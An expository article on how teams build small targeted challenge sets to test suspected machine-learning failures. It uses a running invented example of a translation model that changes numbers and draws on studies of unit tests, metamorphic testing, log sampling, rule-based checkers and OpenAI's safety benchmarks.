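# Targeted challenge sets for suspected model failures: how they are built and what they can establish

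## What a challenge set is and how a suspicion leads to one

A challenge set is a small test set for checking one suspected failure of a machine-learning model, such as a speech recogniser dropping the word "not" or a translation program altering the sums in an invoice. The builder gathers or writes inputs that should trigger the failure if it is real, runs the model on them and counts how often it goes wrong. Practitioners also use the terms golden set, stress test and aggressor set. A team uses the result to judge whether the failure is systematic, what triggers it and how much it hurts users, and so whether it is worth the time and money to fix.

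Ordinary evaluation measures a model's average performance on a held-out test set, which is data the developers kept out of training. Because these data come from the same source as the training data, the score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on similar input, but a poorer guide to how it will do on anything else. Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *ANGLER*, a study of how practitioners choose which model failures to work on, that real requests can look very different from held-out data, and that held-out data tend to share the biases of the training data and so cannot reveal them. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If a model garbles one request in 500, its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, whether the error is a misplaced comma or a wrong dose of medicine.

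Public benchmarks, the published test sets on which many teams compare their models, have a similar limitation. Most language benchmarks are drawn from ordinary text (Belinkov and Glass, 2018, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*), so they contain few rare constructions. Popović and Castilho (2019, *Challenge Test Sets for MT Evaluation*) call such test sets "natural" and contrast them with "challenge" sets, whose builders look for points of difficulty. Because those cases are chosen on purpose, the score no longer predicts everyday performance. For that reason, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017, *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*), who wrote a set of hard English sentences for translation into French, still consider randomly chosen test sets necessary.

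A team looking for failures can also use unit tests, usage logs and information about the training data's coverage. A unit test, a term from software engineering, automatically checks whether an output satisfies a rule, such as that every number in the source sentence must appear in the translation. A usage log records real requests to a deployed model and its responses. Coverage is how well the training data represent a given kind of input. For example, a translation model trained mostly on news reports has poor coverage of the way video-game players talk.

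In an invented example, a team runs an English–Spanish translation model, and someone on the team suspects that it changes numbers, such as by translating 1,250 dollars as 250 dólares. In a real study, Robertson and colleagues asked seven people who work on machine translation to look through English–Spanish translations whose numbers didn't match the source. Some of the seven looked for plain errors of this kind, such as 1,100 dollars becoming 100 dollars.

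### From linguistic test suites to product teams

Computational linguists were building sets of this kind, which they called test suites, by around 1990. *TSNLP* (Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, 1996) describes a suite funded by the European Commission, with about 5,000 test items in each of English, French and German, more than any earlier general-purpose suite. Each item isolates a single phenomenon, such as agreement between subject and verb, in a few words from a restricted vocabulary. More than half of the items are deliberately ungrammatical, because a grammar checker that accepts everything would otherwise get full marks. The builders made these items by replacing, adding, deleting or moving a word in a grammatical sentence. Aerospatiale, a partner in the project, ran the French items through a commercial grammar checker. The checker did well on agreement, did badly on complementation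 (which objects and clauses a verb or adjective may take) and often accepted faulty sentences, a pattern that a single overall score would have hidden.

After that, the method went out of fashion for a couple of decades. Belinkov and Glass speculate that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced it. It returned with neural translation systems, which were much better than their predecessors but much harder to interpret. Researchers could not tell from average scores exactly what had improved, so from 2017 several groups built new challenge sets for these systems. The new sets cover fewer phenomena than the suites of the 1990s, which aimed to be exhaustive. They range from a few hundred sentences, when people write them by hand, to more than a million, when a program extracts them from existing text.

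Such sets do not transfer well to other tasks. Isabelle and Kuhn, in *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* (2018), built a separate set for translating from French to English because the difficulties differ from those of translating from English to French. For example, a system translating into French must choose between *savoir* and *connaître* for "to know", while a system translating into English can use "to know" for both.

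Product teams have adopted a narrower form of the challenge set, starting from something that seems to have gone wrong in their own model rather than from a linguist's list of what is hard about a language. The practice now extends to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, teams without their own tests tend to catch problems only after users encounter them, and then create new failures while fixing old ones.

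### Where suspicions come from

Robertson and colleagues give a detailed account of the early steps, based on interviews with 13 practitioners at Apple. The researchers had been working with a translation team that learned of its problems from bug reports, biases published by academics or random samples of requests, and they wanted to know how people elsewhere in machine learning found problems. Through internal mailing lists and personal referrals, they recruited people who develop or evaluate models inside user-facing products, and they interviewed each for 30 to 45 minutes. The participants included data scientists, engineers, research scientists and managers. Seven worked mainly on computer vision and only one mainly on language. Two of the researchers then coded the interviews for recurring themes.

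Six of the 13 mentioned complaints from users or trials with users. One, a data scientist in image classification, showed an app to other people and discovered that the model put every picture with a hand in it into the same category, often wrongly. The offline tests had missed this because their data came from the same distribution as the training data. In both, hands happened to correlate with that category, so a model that relied on the coincidence scored well. Reports from ordinary users are harder to get, because few people file them and someone who translates into a language they cannot read cannot notice most errors. The invented number error is an exception, since a user who knows no Spanish can see that 1,250 has become 250.

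Five people described brainstorming with those who know either what kinds of input the model handles poorly or what users need. The developer of a gesture-recognition model knew which inputs it would handle poorly, and worked with designers and accessibility experts to find out which of those weaknesses would matter in realistic use. Others took ideas from academic papers, the press and social media. It is easier to brainstorm kinds of failure than specific inputs that cause them, and the resulting lists become outdated. One manager, whose team checks for offensive output, observed that slang changes and that events can make a harmless phrase offensive.

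The practitioners also compared the usage log with the training data. They expected trouble wherever users send many requests of a kind that the training data barely contain, even if nobody had complained. One data scientist gave the example of a classifier whose developers expect evenly balanced categories, while almost 90% of live traffic falls into one. Such a comparison can reveal failures that no one had thought to look for, but it gives only a hint, because a model may do well on unfamiliar input and badly on familiar input. The invented translation team might learn that its users paste in price lists, while its training data are mostly news and film subtitles.

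None of this settles whether a failure is systematic, since every model makes occasional mistakes. The next step, as one manager put it, was "collecting more similar data and testing the model behavior". That collection is the challenge set, and the hard part of building it is deciding what counts as similar. A research scientist on an image-classification team had a failure that seemed to depend on the length of a person's beard. The dataset's labels recorded whether there was a beard but not how long it was, so the scientist couldn't find the relevant pictures by searching the labels. For the translation team, "similar to 1,250 dollars" could mean any number, any sum of money, any number with a comma in it or any line from an invoice. Each reading produces a different set, and the failure may not appear at all in a set built on the wrong one.

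The same scientist thought a stress test was probably closer to reality than a random sample. It can be closer in the kinds of input it contains, if the random sample comes from old training data, but not in their proportions, because the builder chose those.

Thirteen interviews at one company show that these practices exist and how people explain them. They provide little evidence of how common the practices are elsewhere, and none of how often they work, since the researchers relied on what people told them and did not watch anyone build a set. Apple's teams could also inspect their own training data, which is usually impossible for a firm that rents a large language model from another company.

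In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in that position between February and May 2025. The interviewees built products on language models in fields including healthcare, law, education and vehicles, at employers from tiny start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and fifteen worked with domain experts, such as lawyers who check an answer's legal accuracy. Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, which meant typing in requests and seeing whether the answers felt right. Thirteen also tried automated tests, though one called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product.

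Both studies thus include users and experts, but the second does not include the comparison with training data, presumably because few of its teams had training data to compare with. Those teams did a good deal of reading by hand instead. Manual work is not limited to small firms. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a survey of Microsoft teams that spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing.

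Some of the informal checks were systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for a series of fictional characters, recorded the results in a very large spreadsheet and scored each out of ten. Another participant built a list of explicit quality markers by going back to outputs that had felt wrong and asking exactly what was wrong with them. User feedback was easy to count but hard to interpret. A participant from legal research explained that a thumbs-down does not show which of several very specific errors occurred. Another described sessions in which engineers saw a bug while the user was delighted with what the product had done. The participants came through professional networks and conferences, so they probably care more about evaluation than most, but 17 of them still had trouble turning results into fixes.

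### From reading outputs to a testable claim

A suspicion such as "the model changes numbers" is too vague to test, so a team reads outputs to make it more specific. The guide *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025, revised September 2026) describes a procedure for this, adapted from qualitative research. A reviewer who knows the subject gathers traces (full records of single interactions) and writes a free-form note on what is wrong with each. If one error leads to others, the reviewer need only note the earliest. The reviewer does the first 30 traces before looking at any suggestions from an AI assistant, then groups the notes by type of failure and counts each group. The assistant can then search the remaining traces for likely examples of these failures, which the reviewer accepts or rejects. The work ends when new traces stop adding or changing groups.

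Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied traces, a rule of thumb that they don't support with an experiment. A random sample of 100 traces would miss a failure that affects one request in 500 about four times out of five. Choosing traces to read based on an existing suspicion improves the odds of finding such a failure.

Suppose the invented team reads 100 translations from its usage log, all with digits in the source. In five, the Spanish has 1.250 where the English has 1,250. In two, the day and month of a date are swapped. In three, the value of a number has changed, and each time the English number had a thousands comma. Only these three show the failure the team suspected. Translation practitioners in the study by Robertson and colleagues sorted mismatches in much the same way, and one of them valued being able to tell quickly whether a mismatch was a serious translation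 problem or just formatting.

Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the scoring rules before looking at any data. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) supports this view with evidence that reading outputs changes people's idea of what counts as a failure. It studied nine experienced developers who graded a language model's outputs, using a tool that chooses automatic checks to match a person's grades. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading was also how they discovered their criteria. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others adjusted the ones they had. Two developers had required that everything the model extracted from a text be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs fell short, they wanted to require it only of most.

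Part of the reason is that a criterion stated in words leaves some cases undecided until the model produces one. All the participants wanted results without hashtags, but one meant that "#Nike" should yield nothing and another that it should yield "Nike", so the same automatic check suited only one of the two. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as more assignments come in.

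Later studies have also seen criteria change. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, experts made their criteria more descriptive during a first review of the scoring rubric. When they compared a chatbot's answers with the scores a language model had given those answers, their own judgements disagreed with the model's rankings. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, as the nine developers had done, but left open how much of this was a real change of standard and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs. Some concerns that people had raised beforehand faded once they read actual outputs.

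That doubt matters for a challenge set. Relaxing "all" to "most" weakens the criterion to match what the model already does. Accepting 1.250 for 1,250 does not, because many Spanish readers write the number that way regardless of what the model does. A sensible rule is to change a criterion only for reasons that would hold however often the model produced that output, to regrade the earlier cases afterwards, and to fix the wording before scoring new ones.

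The wording also has to be exact enough for a second person to apply. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) gave ten people who had experience building question-answering models a published description of one error type (answers with imprecise boundaries) and asked them to find all such errors by a particular model. The groups they produced ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One person counted answers that were off by at most two words at either end, while another counted any inexact answer that overlapped heavily with the correct one. Both definitions are reasonable. The participants nonetheless rated their accuracy in reproducing the original group at 4.8 out of 5 on average.

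The same study shows why reading only failures can mislead. Four of the ten participants believed that distractors misled the model, so that when the right answer was a person, it would pick another person from the same passage. The errors seemed to support this, since 192 of them, 5.7% of the total, fitted the description. But when Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers, they found that the model was exactly right on 80% of the questions whose answer was a named entity (a person, a date, a quantity and so on), and on 79% of those where the passage also contained a distractor of the same type. The presence of a distractor made almost no difference to the overall rate, and the participants who had held the theory dropped or revised it. A claim about a failure needs a comparison group because what the failures have in common is often also present in the successes.

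The invented team can now write its suspicion down in a form that could turn out to be false:

> The Spanish translation changes a number's value more often for English sentences that contain a number of 1,000 or more, written with a comma, than for sentences of similar length and subject whose numbers are all below 1,000. A translation passes if every number in the source appears with the same value, in digits or in words, whatever the thousands separator. The claim is wrong if the failure rate is no higher for the large numbers than for the small ones on sentences that nobody on the team has read yet.

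This claim specifies the inputs, the failure, the pass criterion, the comparison group and the result that would refute it. "Whatever the thousands separator" lets both 1.250 and an untouched 1,250 pass, although a reader in Spain might take the second for one and a quarter. A team that worries about such readers would write a stricter rule. The test requires unread sentences because the team noticed the three translations that raised the suspicion only because they failed, so those translations cannot also test it. Every number with a thousands comma is also a large number, so a gap between the two groups would not show whether the comma or the size causes the model's errors.

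## Building a set from failed unit tests

The usage log contains plenty of unread sentences that could be used to test a precise claim, but it has no reference translations (correct versions written by a professional), and commissioning one for every request would cost far too much. A unit test avoids the need for references by checking something that should be true of any good translation. For example, "The deposit is 1,250 dollars" can be translated into Spanish in many ways, but all of them should include 1,250. A program can look for the number in both texts without knowing the right translation, and collect the pairs in which it is missing from the translation.

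Robertson and colleagues built challenge sets this way for Angler, their tool for exploring such sets. Their unit tests use regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "one or more digits in a row", and a rule about what each match requires of the translation. They ran the tests on usage logs and training data alike, and the sentences that failed a given test became one set. They illustrate six checks:

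| What the translation must do | English source | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same emoji | "You're from Germany." and an emoji | The same emoji | A different emoji |
| Keep the same web address | "Visit" and the address of the SIGCHI site | The same address | "sigchi" shortened to "chi" |
| Add no profanity | You painted eggs. | Pintaste huevos. | Pintaste cojones. |
| Keep the exclamation | Please sit down! | ¡Por favor siéntate! | Por favor siéntate |
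| Keep the question | Will I have a scar? | ¿Tendré una cicatriz? | Tendré una cicatriz? |
| Keep the same numeral | It was in 2015. | Fue en 2015. | Fue en 2051. |

The emoji, address and numeral checks test whether the translation contains an exact copy of each such item in the source. The punctuation checks depend on the language, since Spanish needs a mark at both ends of a question and Chinese needs its own form of the closing mark. The profanity check flags a translation that contains a listed offensive word when the source has none, so its accuracy depends on which words are listed. The Spanish word *huevos* means "eggs" but is also slang for testicles, so a list that included it would flag a correct translation about eggs.

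The failures also differ in importance. Changing 2015 to 2051 misinforms the reader, while a missing "¿" only looks careless. Robertson and colleagues call their tests "blunt and imperfect" because the sets contain some perfect translations and some errors pass every test. The practitioners who tried the tool still liked the tests because they catch glaring mistakes and fit easily into existing work, but five of the seven wanted to refine the rules.

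### Writing the inputs as well as the rule

Rules that run over a log find failures only on sentences that users have already sent. With CheckList, a method and software tool, testers also write or alter the inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList's three types of test and reports results on sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The failure rates below are for the classifier that Google was selling at the time.

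- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with a known answer. A template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" generates sentences like "I didn't love the food", which should come out negative. Google's model failed on 76.4% of them.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline. The model's answer changed in 20.8% of cases.
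- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive, but adding negative phrases of this kind did so 34.6% of the time.

Minimum functionality tests need a correct answer for every case, but whoever writes the template can specify the answers in it, so the cases don't have to be labeled one by one. Invariance and directional tests can use any text from the log because they don't need correct answers.

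Unit tests can expose a weakness that doesn't show up on ordinary benchmark sentences. BERT, a research model, was 91.5% accurate on benchmark sentences containing a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the time on template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

In one of two user studies by Ribeiro and colleagues, the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model spent about five hours using CheckList. The team already had its own test sets for negation and emoji, and had repeatedly fixed bugs that customers reported. It thought of about 30 tests, implemented about 20 with the researchers' help and found many bugs it had not known about. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these bugs the team would have found in five hours of concentrated testing without CheckList.

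The other study compared three groups of six people, all with experience in language processing. Each person spent two hours, including instructions, testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. One group had no guidance, another had a list of capabilities to test, such as negation and the order of events, and the third had both the list and the template software. Participants wrote only minimum functionality tests.

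| Average per person | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of six. The participants judged which bugs were worth fixing, but another person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical totals.

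### Detectors for rare errors

Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) argue in *SALTED* that fixed test cases suit translation poorly, partly because a sentence has several valid translations. A model may also translate "feet" correctly in one sentence and wrongly in the next, and after retraining it may fail on different sentences. Some mistakes may turn up only once in a million sentences. Raunak and colleagues therefore wrote rule-based detectors for seven kinds of error, including wrong numbers, units and currencies, and ran them on up to a million translated sentences.

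The researchers built the detector for physical units for English-to-German translation. It uses a table that pairs each English unit with its permitted German translations. If the source contains "miles" and the translation contains none of the permitted words, the detector flags the translation. In each round, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen flagged cases. In the first round, 72 were real errors. Many of the rest were idioms or approximations, such as "missed by a mile", which a good translation can express without mentioning a mile. The researchers restricted the detector to units that follow a number, and 94 of the next 100 cases were real errors. The remaining false alarms came from gaps in the table, which lacked *Morgen* as a translation of "acres". After they filled the gaps, all 100 cases in the next sample were real errors.

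They then tried the finished detectors on 250,000 new sentences and a different translation system. Only the number detector raised false alarms, five out of 67, and all five involved oddly written fractions such as "1.1/2 hours".

Raunak and colleagues accepted that narrow rules would miss errors, because they wanted counts they could trust without rereading every case. In January 2021, they translated 100,000 English sentences with three commercial systems. The detectors found 318 errors in Google's translations, 54 in Amazon's and 25 in Microsoft's, of which 96, 27 and 11, respectively, were mistranslated numbers. These counts are best read as minimums, because the researchers checked the flagged translations but did not estimate how many errors the detectors missed. A system with few flags might make more mistakes of a kind the rules do not cover.

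### Comparing the model's outputs with each other

CheckList's invariance and directional tests adapt metamorphic testing, which was proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a tester who does not know the square of a number but knows that the square of its negative must be the same. A metamorphic relation states that if two or more inputs are related in one way, their outputs must be related in another. The test fails if the inputs are related as specified but the outputs are not. In the invented example, the team could change 1,250 to 1,350 in an English sentence and require that the two translations differ only in that number.

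Changing inputs can also produce rare errors in bulk. Raunak and colleagues replaced the units in existing sentences, such as changing "43 mm" to "43 feet", and ran the new sentences through their own translation system. The unit detector flagged 4,503 of the 204,029 new sentences (2.2%). The rate for their systems on ordinary news sentences was below 0.02%, but part of that gap arises because most ordinary sentences mention no unit.

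In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 relations. On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of tests, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The researchers read more than 900 of the violations and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little. For example, one relation required the same answer after a misspelling, but the program had changed "capital of Chile" to "apitpul of Chile".

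Repeating the test does not remove these false alarms. Of those caused by a badly altered input, 46% recurred in all ten repetitions, compared with 21% of the real faults. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models, but badly altered inputs are a problem with any model.

Metamorphic tests also miss errors. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. If the invented translation model always drops the first digit and the comma, 1,250 becomes 250 and 1,350 becomes 350. Both translations are wrong, but the test passes because they differ only in the digit that was changed.

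### False alarms and missed errors

Harmless differences in format cause many false alarms. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the same 250 school maths problems in eleven languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French. Much of the gap came from the scoring program, which deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it turned 2.000, a French way of writing two thousand, into 2. Correcting this for French raised GPT-5's score by about 10 points, and once the researchers had also corrected faulty questions in the test, the gap fell to 1.2 points, or three questions. Much of a challenge set built from the original French failures would therefore have been problems the model had answered correctly.

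The problem is widespread among the rule-based checkers that developers use when training language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the expected answer only in language, format or notation. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples where the difference is as slight as writing "f(x)=2x" without the spaces in the answer key.

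A looser rule rejects fewer correct answers but may accept wrong ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a faulty maths checker that accepted 83% of wrong answers, often because the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer. A strict version accepted none of them. Gupta and Joshi describe another checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

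A number copied exactly into a translation can still mislead. Readers in Spain might take 1,250 to mean one and a quarter, because Spanish uses the comma as a decimal separator. German does too, and in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) scores numbers translated between English and German with one point for the value and another for the format.

Rules for checking AI agents have a similar problem. They usually check what the agent did at each step, and someone has to decide what to require. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model extracts the rules from the agent's instructions, for example that a payment method must exist in the customer's profile. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses eight hand-written rules for an agent that handles refunds, including one that the refund must match the authorised amount. It also tests a rule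 that requires the same order of steps as a reference solution. Because this rule treated one acceptable route as the only one, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the other rules, mostly because the agent had handed a case to a human more than once or without first checking eligibility.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) applies 20 rules to 456 runs of a telecoms agent. A separately written program agreed with the original on all 9,120 verdicts, which is good evidence that the code is right. But both programs used the same wording of the rules, so comparing them would not reveal a misreading of the company's policy in that wording. The agent broke one rule, against combining ordinary text and a tool call in a single message, in 452 of the runs. The paper reports these failures separately because they would have dominated the results.

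Automatic scoring rules can leave hard cases for a person to decide. In *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation*, Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues (2020) used regular expressions to judge 11 systems' translations of about 5,500 test sentences. The rules left about 10% of the cases undecided, so a linguist spent 45 hours resolving them and extended the rules to cover similar cases in future.

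### How much the invented team's rule finds

Researchers have found number errors in real translation systems for years. In *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that major commercial systems failed many tests of number translation. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B had error rates of up to 20% on large units such as "million" and "billion" when translating between Chinese and English.

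In the invented example, one month's usage log contains 1,000,000 requests, and 80,000 of them include a number in digits. The team's rule deletes commas and full stops from every number, then flags a translation if any of the source's numbers is missing. Since 1,250 and 1.250 both become 1250, the rule doesn't flag a translation that only changes the separator. It flags 2,000 translations.

Some of the flagged translations are acceptable, such as *doce* for 12 and 17:30 for 5:30 pm. The team reads a random sample of 100 flagged translations and finds 40 real errors. The rule's precision, the share of flagged translations that are real errors, is therefore about 40%, so about 800 of the 2,000 flagged translations are wrong.

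The rule misses other errors. An English billion is a thousand million, but a Spanish *billón* is a million million. The rule therefore flags the correct translation of "2 billion dollars", *2.000 millones de dólares*, but accepts *2 billones de dólares*, which is a thousand times too much. Deleting separators also makes 24.70 and 2,470 look the same, so the rule misses a change from one to the other, which Raunak and colleagues give as an example of a number error.

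To estimate how many errors the rule misses, the team reads 400 of the 78,000 unflagged translations at random and finds two errors. That is 0.5%, or about 390 errors in all. The rule's recall, meaning the share of all errors that it flags, is then:

> 800 ÷ (800 + 390) ≈ 67%

With only two errors found, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 50 to 1,400, so recall could be anywhere from 36% to 94%, even if the figure of 800 is exact. Reading more unflagged cases would narrow this range far more than reading more flagged ones.

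Both samples must be random because the team multiplies the share of errors in each sample by the size of the group it came from. This works only if every case in the group had the same chance of selection. The first 100 flagged cases in the log, for example, might all come from one customer's price list. If the team picked flagged translations that looked wrong, it would overestimate precision. If it searched the unflagged ones for the word "billion", it would probably overestimate the number of missed errors and so underestimate recall.

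Even with 40% precision, the rule saves a lot of reading. To collect 100 real errors, the team would have to read about 250 flagged translations, compared with about 6,700 chosen at random from all those with numbers. Low precision matters less here than it did for Raunak and colleagues, because someone will read every case before it enters the set.

Low recall is harder to repair. A set made only of flagged cases will never contain *2 billones* for "2 billion", because the rule does not flag it. The set also leaves out the correct translations that kept their digits, which are the great majority, so it cannot show whether the model fails more often on large numbers than on small ones. Errors make up 40% of the flagged cases, but that share is the rule's precision and does not measure the model's failure rate. If the team changed the rule to accept *doce*, the share would rise without any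 change in the model. To test its claim, the team has to choose cases by what the English sentence contains, before looking at the translation.

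## Building a set from user logs

A customer of the invented translation team reports that the model translated "The deposit is 1,250 dollars" as *El depósito es de 250 dólares*. The team finds the request in its usage log and reruns the sentence on the model version that made the error to see whether the error recurs. The team then needs similar sentences.

The easiest way to find requests with large numbers is to search the English text. A pattern for one to three digits, a comma and three more digits matches 12,000 of the month's 1,000,000 requests, and the team draws 300 of these at random. Someone reads the 300 English sentences with the translations hidden, so that a bad translation can't influence the decision to keep a case. Ten contain no large number, only lists typed without spaces, such as "rooms 2,114 and 115". Another 31 come from a program that checks every few minutes whether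 the service is running. Sixty are lines from one shop's price list, identical except for the product and the price.

The team keeps one line of the price list and drops the other 59, which leaves 200 cases. Sixty near-copies would probably all pass or all fail, so they would provide little more information than one case while making up almost a quarter of the set. The team notes that the remaining line stands for 60 requests, because any estimate of how often users meet the failure has to count them all. Spam also needs care, because a person who pastes an email promising 1,000,000 dollars into a translator may genuinely want to find out what it is.

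Two people who read Spanish then grade the translations separately, using the pass criterion the team has already set. Anthropic recommends writing test cases on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also recommends keeping a reference solution for each case, meaning an output known to pass, to show that the case is solvable and that the grader works. The team repeats the procedure for a comparison group of sentences whose numbers are all below 1,000.

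For each case, the team records the date, the model version, any change to the text, and the search or report that produced it. For a search, the team also records how many requests matched and how many it drew. Suppose 10 of 200 translations drawn from the logs fail, a rate of 5%. If a colleague later adds 40 sentences from customer complaints, all of which fail, the rate rises to 21% although the model is the same. The team needs the record to tell the two groups apart.

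### Ways of choosing cases

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, compare five ways to choose logged requests for review: random draws, clustering, extreme values, classifiers and user feedback. Clustering groups requests with similar content, and the team then picks examples from each group. A team can also search the log, either for a pattern of characters or by embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding search returns the requests whose lists are closest to that of the reported failure.

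In the invented log, these methods would turn up different cases:

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Failures of any kind, roughly as often as users meet them | Rare failures, unless the draw is very large |
| Clustering | Small groups of unusual requests, such as recipes | Differences the grouping ignores, such as a comma in a number |
| Extreme values | Very long inputs, or translations much shorter than their source | One lost digit in an ordinary sentence |
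| Pattern search | Every number written like 1,250 | "1250" and "twelve hundred and fifty" |
| Embedding search | Other sentences about deposits and rent, however worded | Large numbers in sentences about football crowds |
| Classifier | Translations that resemble known failures | Failures of a new kind |
| User flags | Errors that users noticed and minded | Errors they couldn't see or didn't report |

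For number errors, the pattern search is the best start, because the suspected trigger is the form of the text. If the model seemed to garble tenancy agreements instead, an embedding search would work better, because those agreements share a subject but no particular string of characters.

A small random sample will usually miss a rare failure, so Husain and Shankar advise searching for signals that tend to accompany it, such as retries, unusually long traces or a known input pattern. They would still keep some random traces in every batch, because these may reveal failures that the current signals don't cover.

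The method used to find cases also determines what their failure rate means. Searching the English text selects cases by input alone, so a random sample of the results gives a fair estimate of how often the model fails on that kind of input. Classifiers that look for bad translations and user flags both select cases by output, so the share of failures among those cases measures the precision of the selection method rather than how often the model fails.

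A more elaborate method, active learning, uses each label to decide what to read next. In a demonstration by Shankar, the AI coding assistant Claude Code groups the traces and picks examples from each group for a person to label. After each new label, the assistant updates its list of failure types and looks for similar cases or for different failures. This should find failures faster than random reading. But because every choice depends on earlier labels, the share of failures in the resulting set is hard to interpret, and the cases are better suited to defining a failure than to measuring how often it occurs.

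### Errors that users do not report

Users file few complaints because doing so takes "a lot of [effort] and willingness", as one engineer told Robertson and colleagues. Some products can collect feedback automatically, such as a predictive keyboard that logs whether the user accepts or rejects each suggested word. A translation service must rely on weaker signals, such as a user rewording a sentence and sending it again.

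Anthropic describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and says it leans towards severe problems. A set built from complaints to the hypothetical team would therefore contain many wrong invoice totals and few wrong page numbers, even if the model got both wrong equally often.

Users also can't report errors they don't recognize. An English speaker who knows no Spanish may spot a missing digit, but will probably accept the wrong *2 billones* as a translation of "2 billion" and may well complain about the correct *2.000 millones*. Flags can miss errors and pick out good translations, so someone who reads both languages has to check each one before it enters the set. Similarly, people often ask a chatbot a factual question because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly equipped to notice a wrong one.

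### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing and risks of new models, describe two sets drawn from real ChatGPT conversations. One of them, the Production Benchmarks, tests whether a model produces content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as threats or instructions for self-harm.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced the set because models had become too good at the older test. ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and use software, scored a perfect 1.000 in six of that test's eight categories and did no better overall than o3, an earlier model. The new set contains deliberately harder conversations that run over many turns and cover several languages. A language model grades the responses. On the new set, ChatGPT agent scored from 0.803 for threatening harassment to 0.989 for extremism, and it beat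 o3 in all eleven categories.

In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for mental health and for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It built them, like the rest of the set, around cases that its existing models had not handled well, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In the first card, it had called the conversations "representative of production data". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses the phrase "representative of challenging examples from production data", which more accurately describes a set chosen for difficulty. The cards don't give the number of conversations or explain how OpenAI searched for them.

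Choosing cases that existing models handled badly puts those models at a disadvantage in comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this point about a separate test, whose prompts attacker models had designed to defeat earlier models, and calls those models' lower scores "expected". The same reasoning applies to the Production Benchmarks, which test many of the older models' weaknesses but may test few that are specific to a new model. A higher score is good evidence that the old failures have become rarer, but weak evidence that no new ones have replaced them.

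Cases from logs can also be graded wrongly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations, so the drop didn't show that GPT-5.5 had become more hateful.

OpenAI has kept changing the set. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it merged the overlapping hate and harassment categories and renamed "violence" as "gore". In the Astra card, from September, the main measure became the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its responses. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, since its policies, graders and data change too. A team that changes its own set needs to rerun older models on the new version to compare them with the new model.

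### Conversations flagged for factual errors

The other set tests for hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. It consists of ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors, with identifying details removed. OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in ordinary use.

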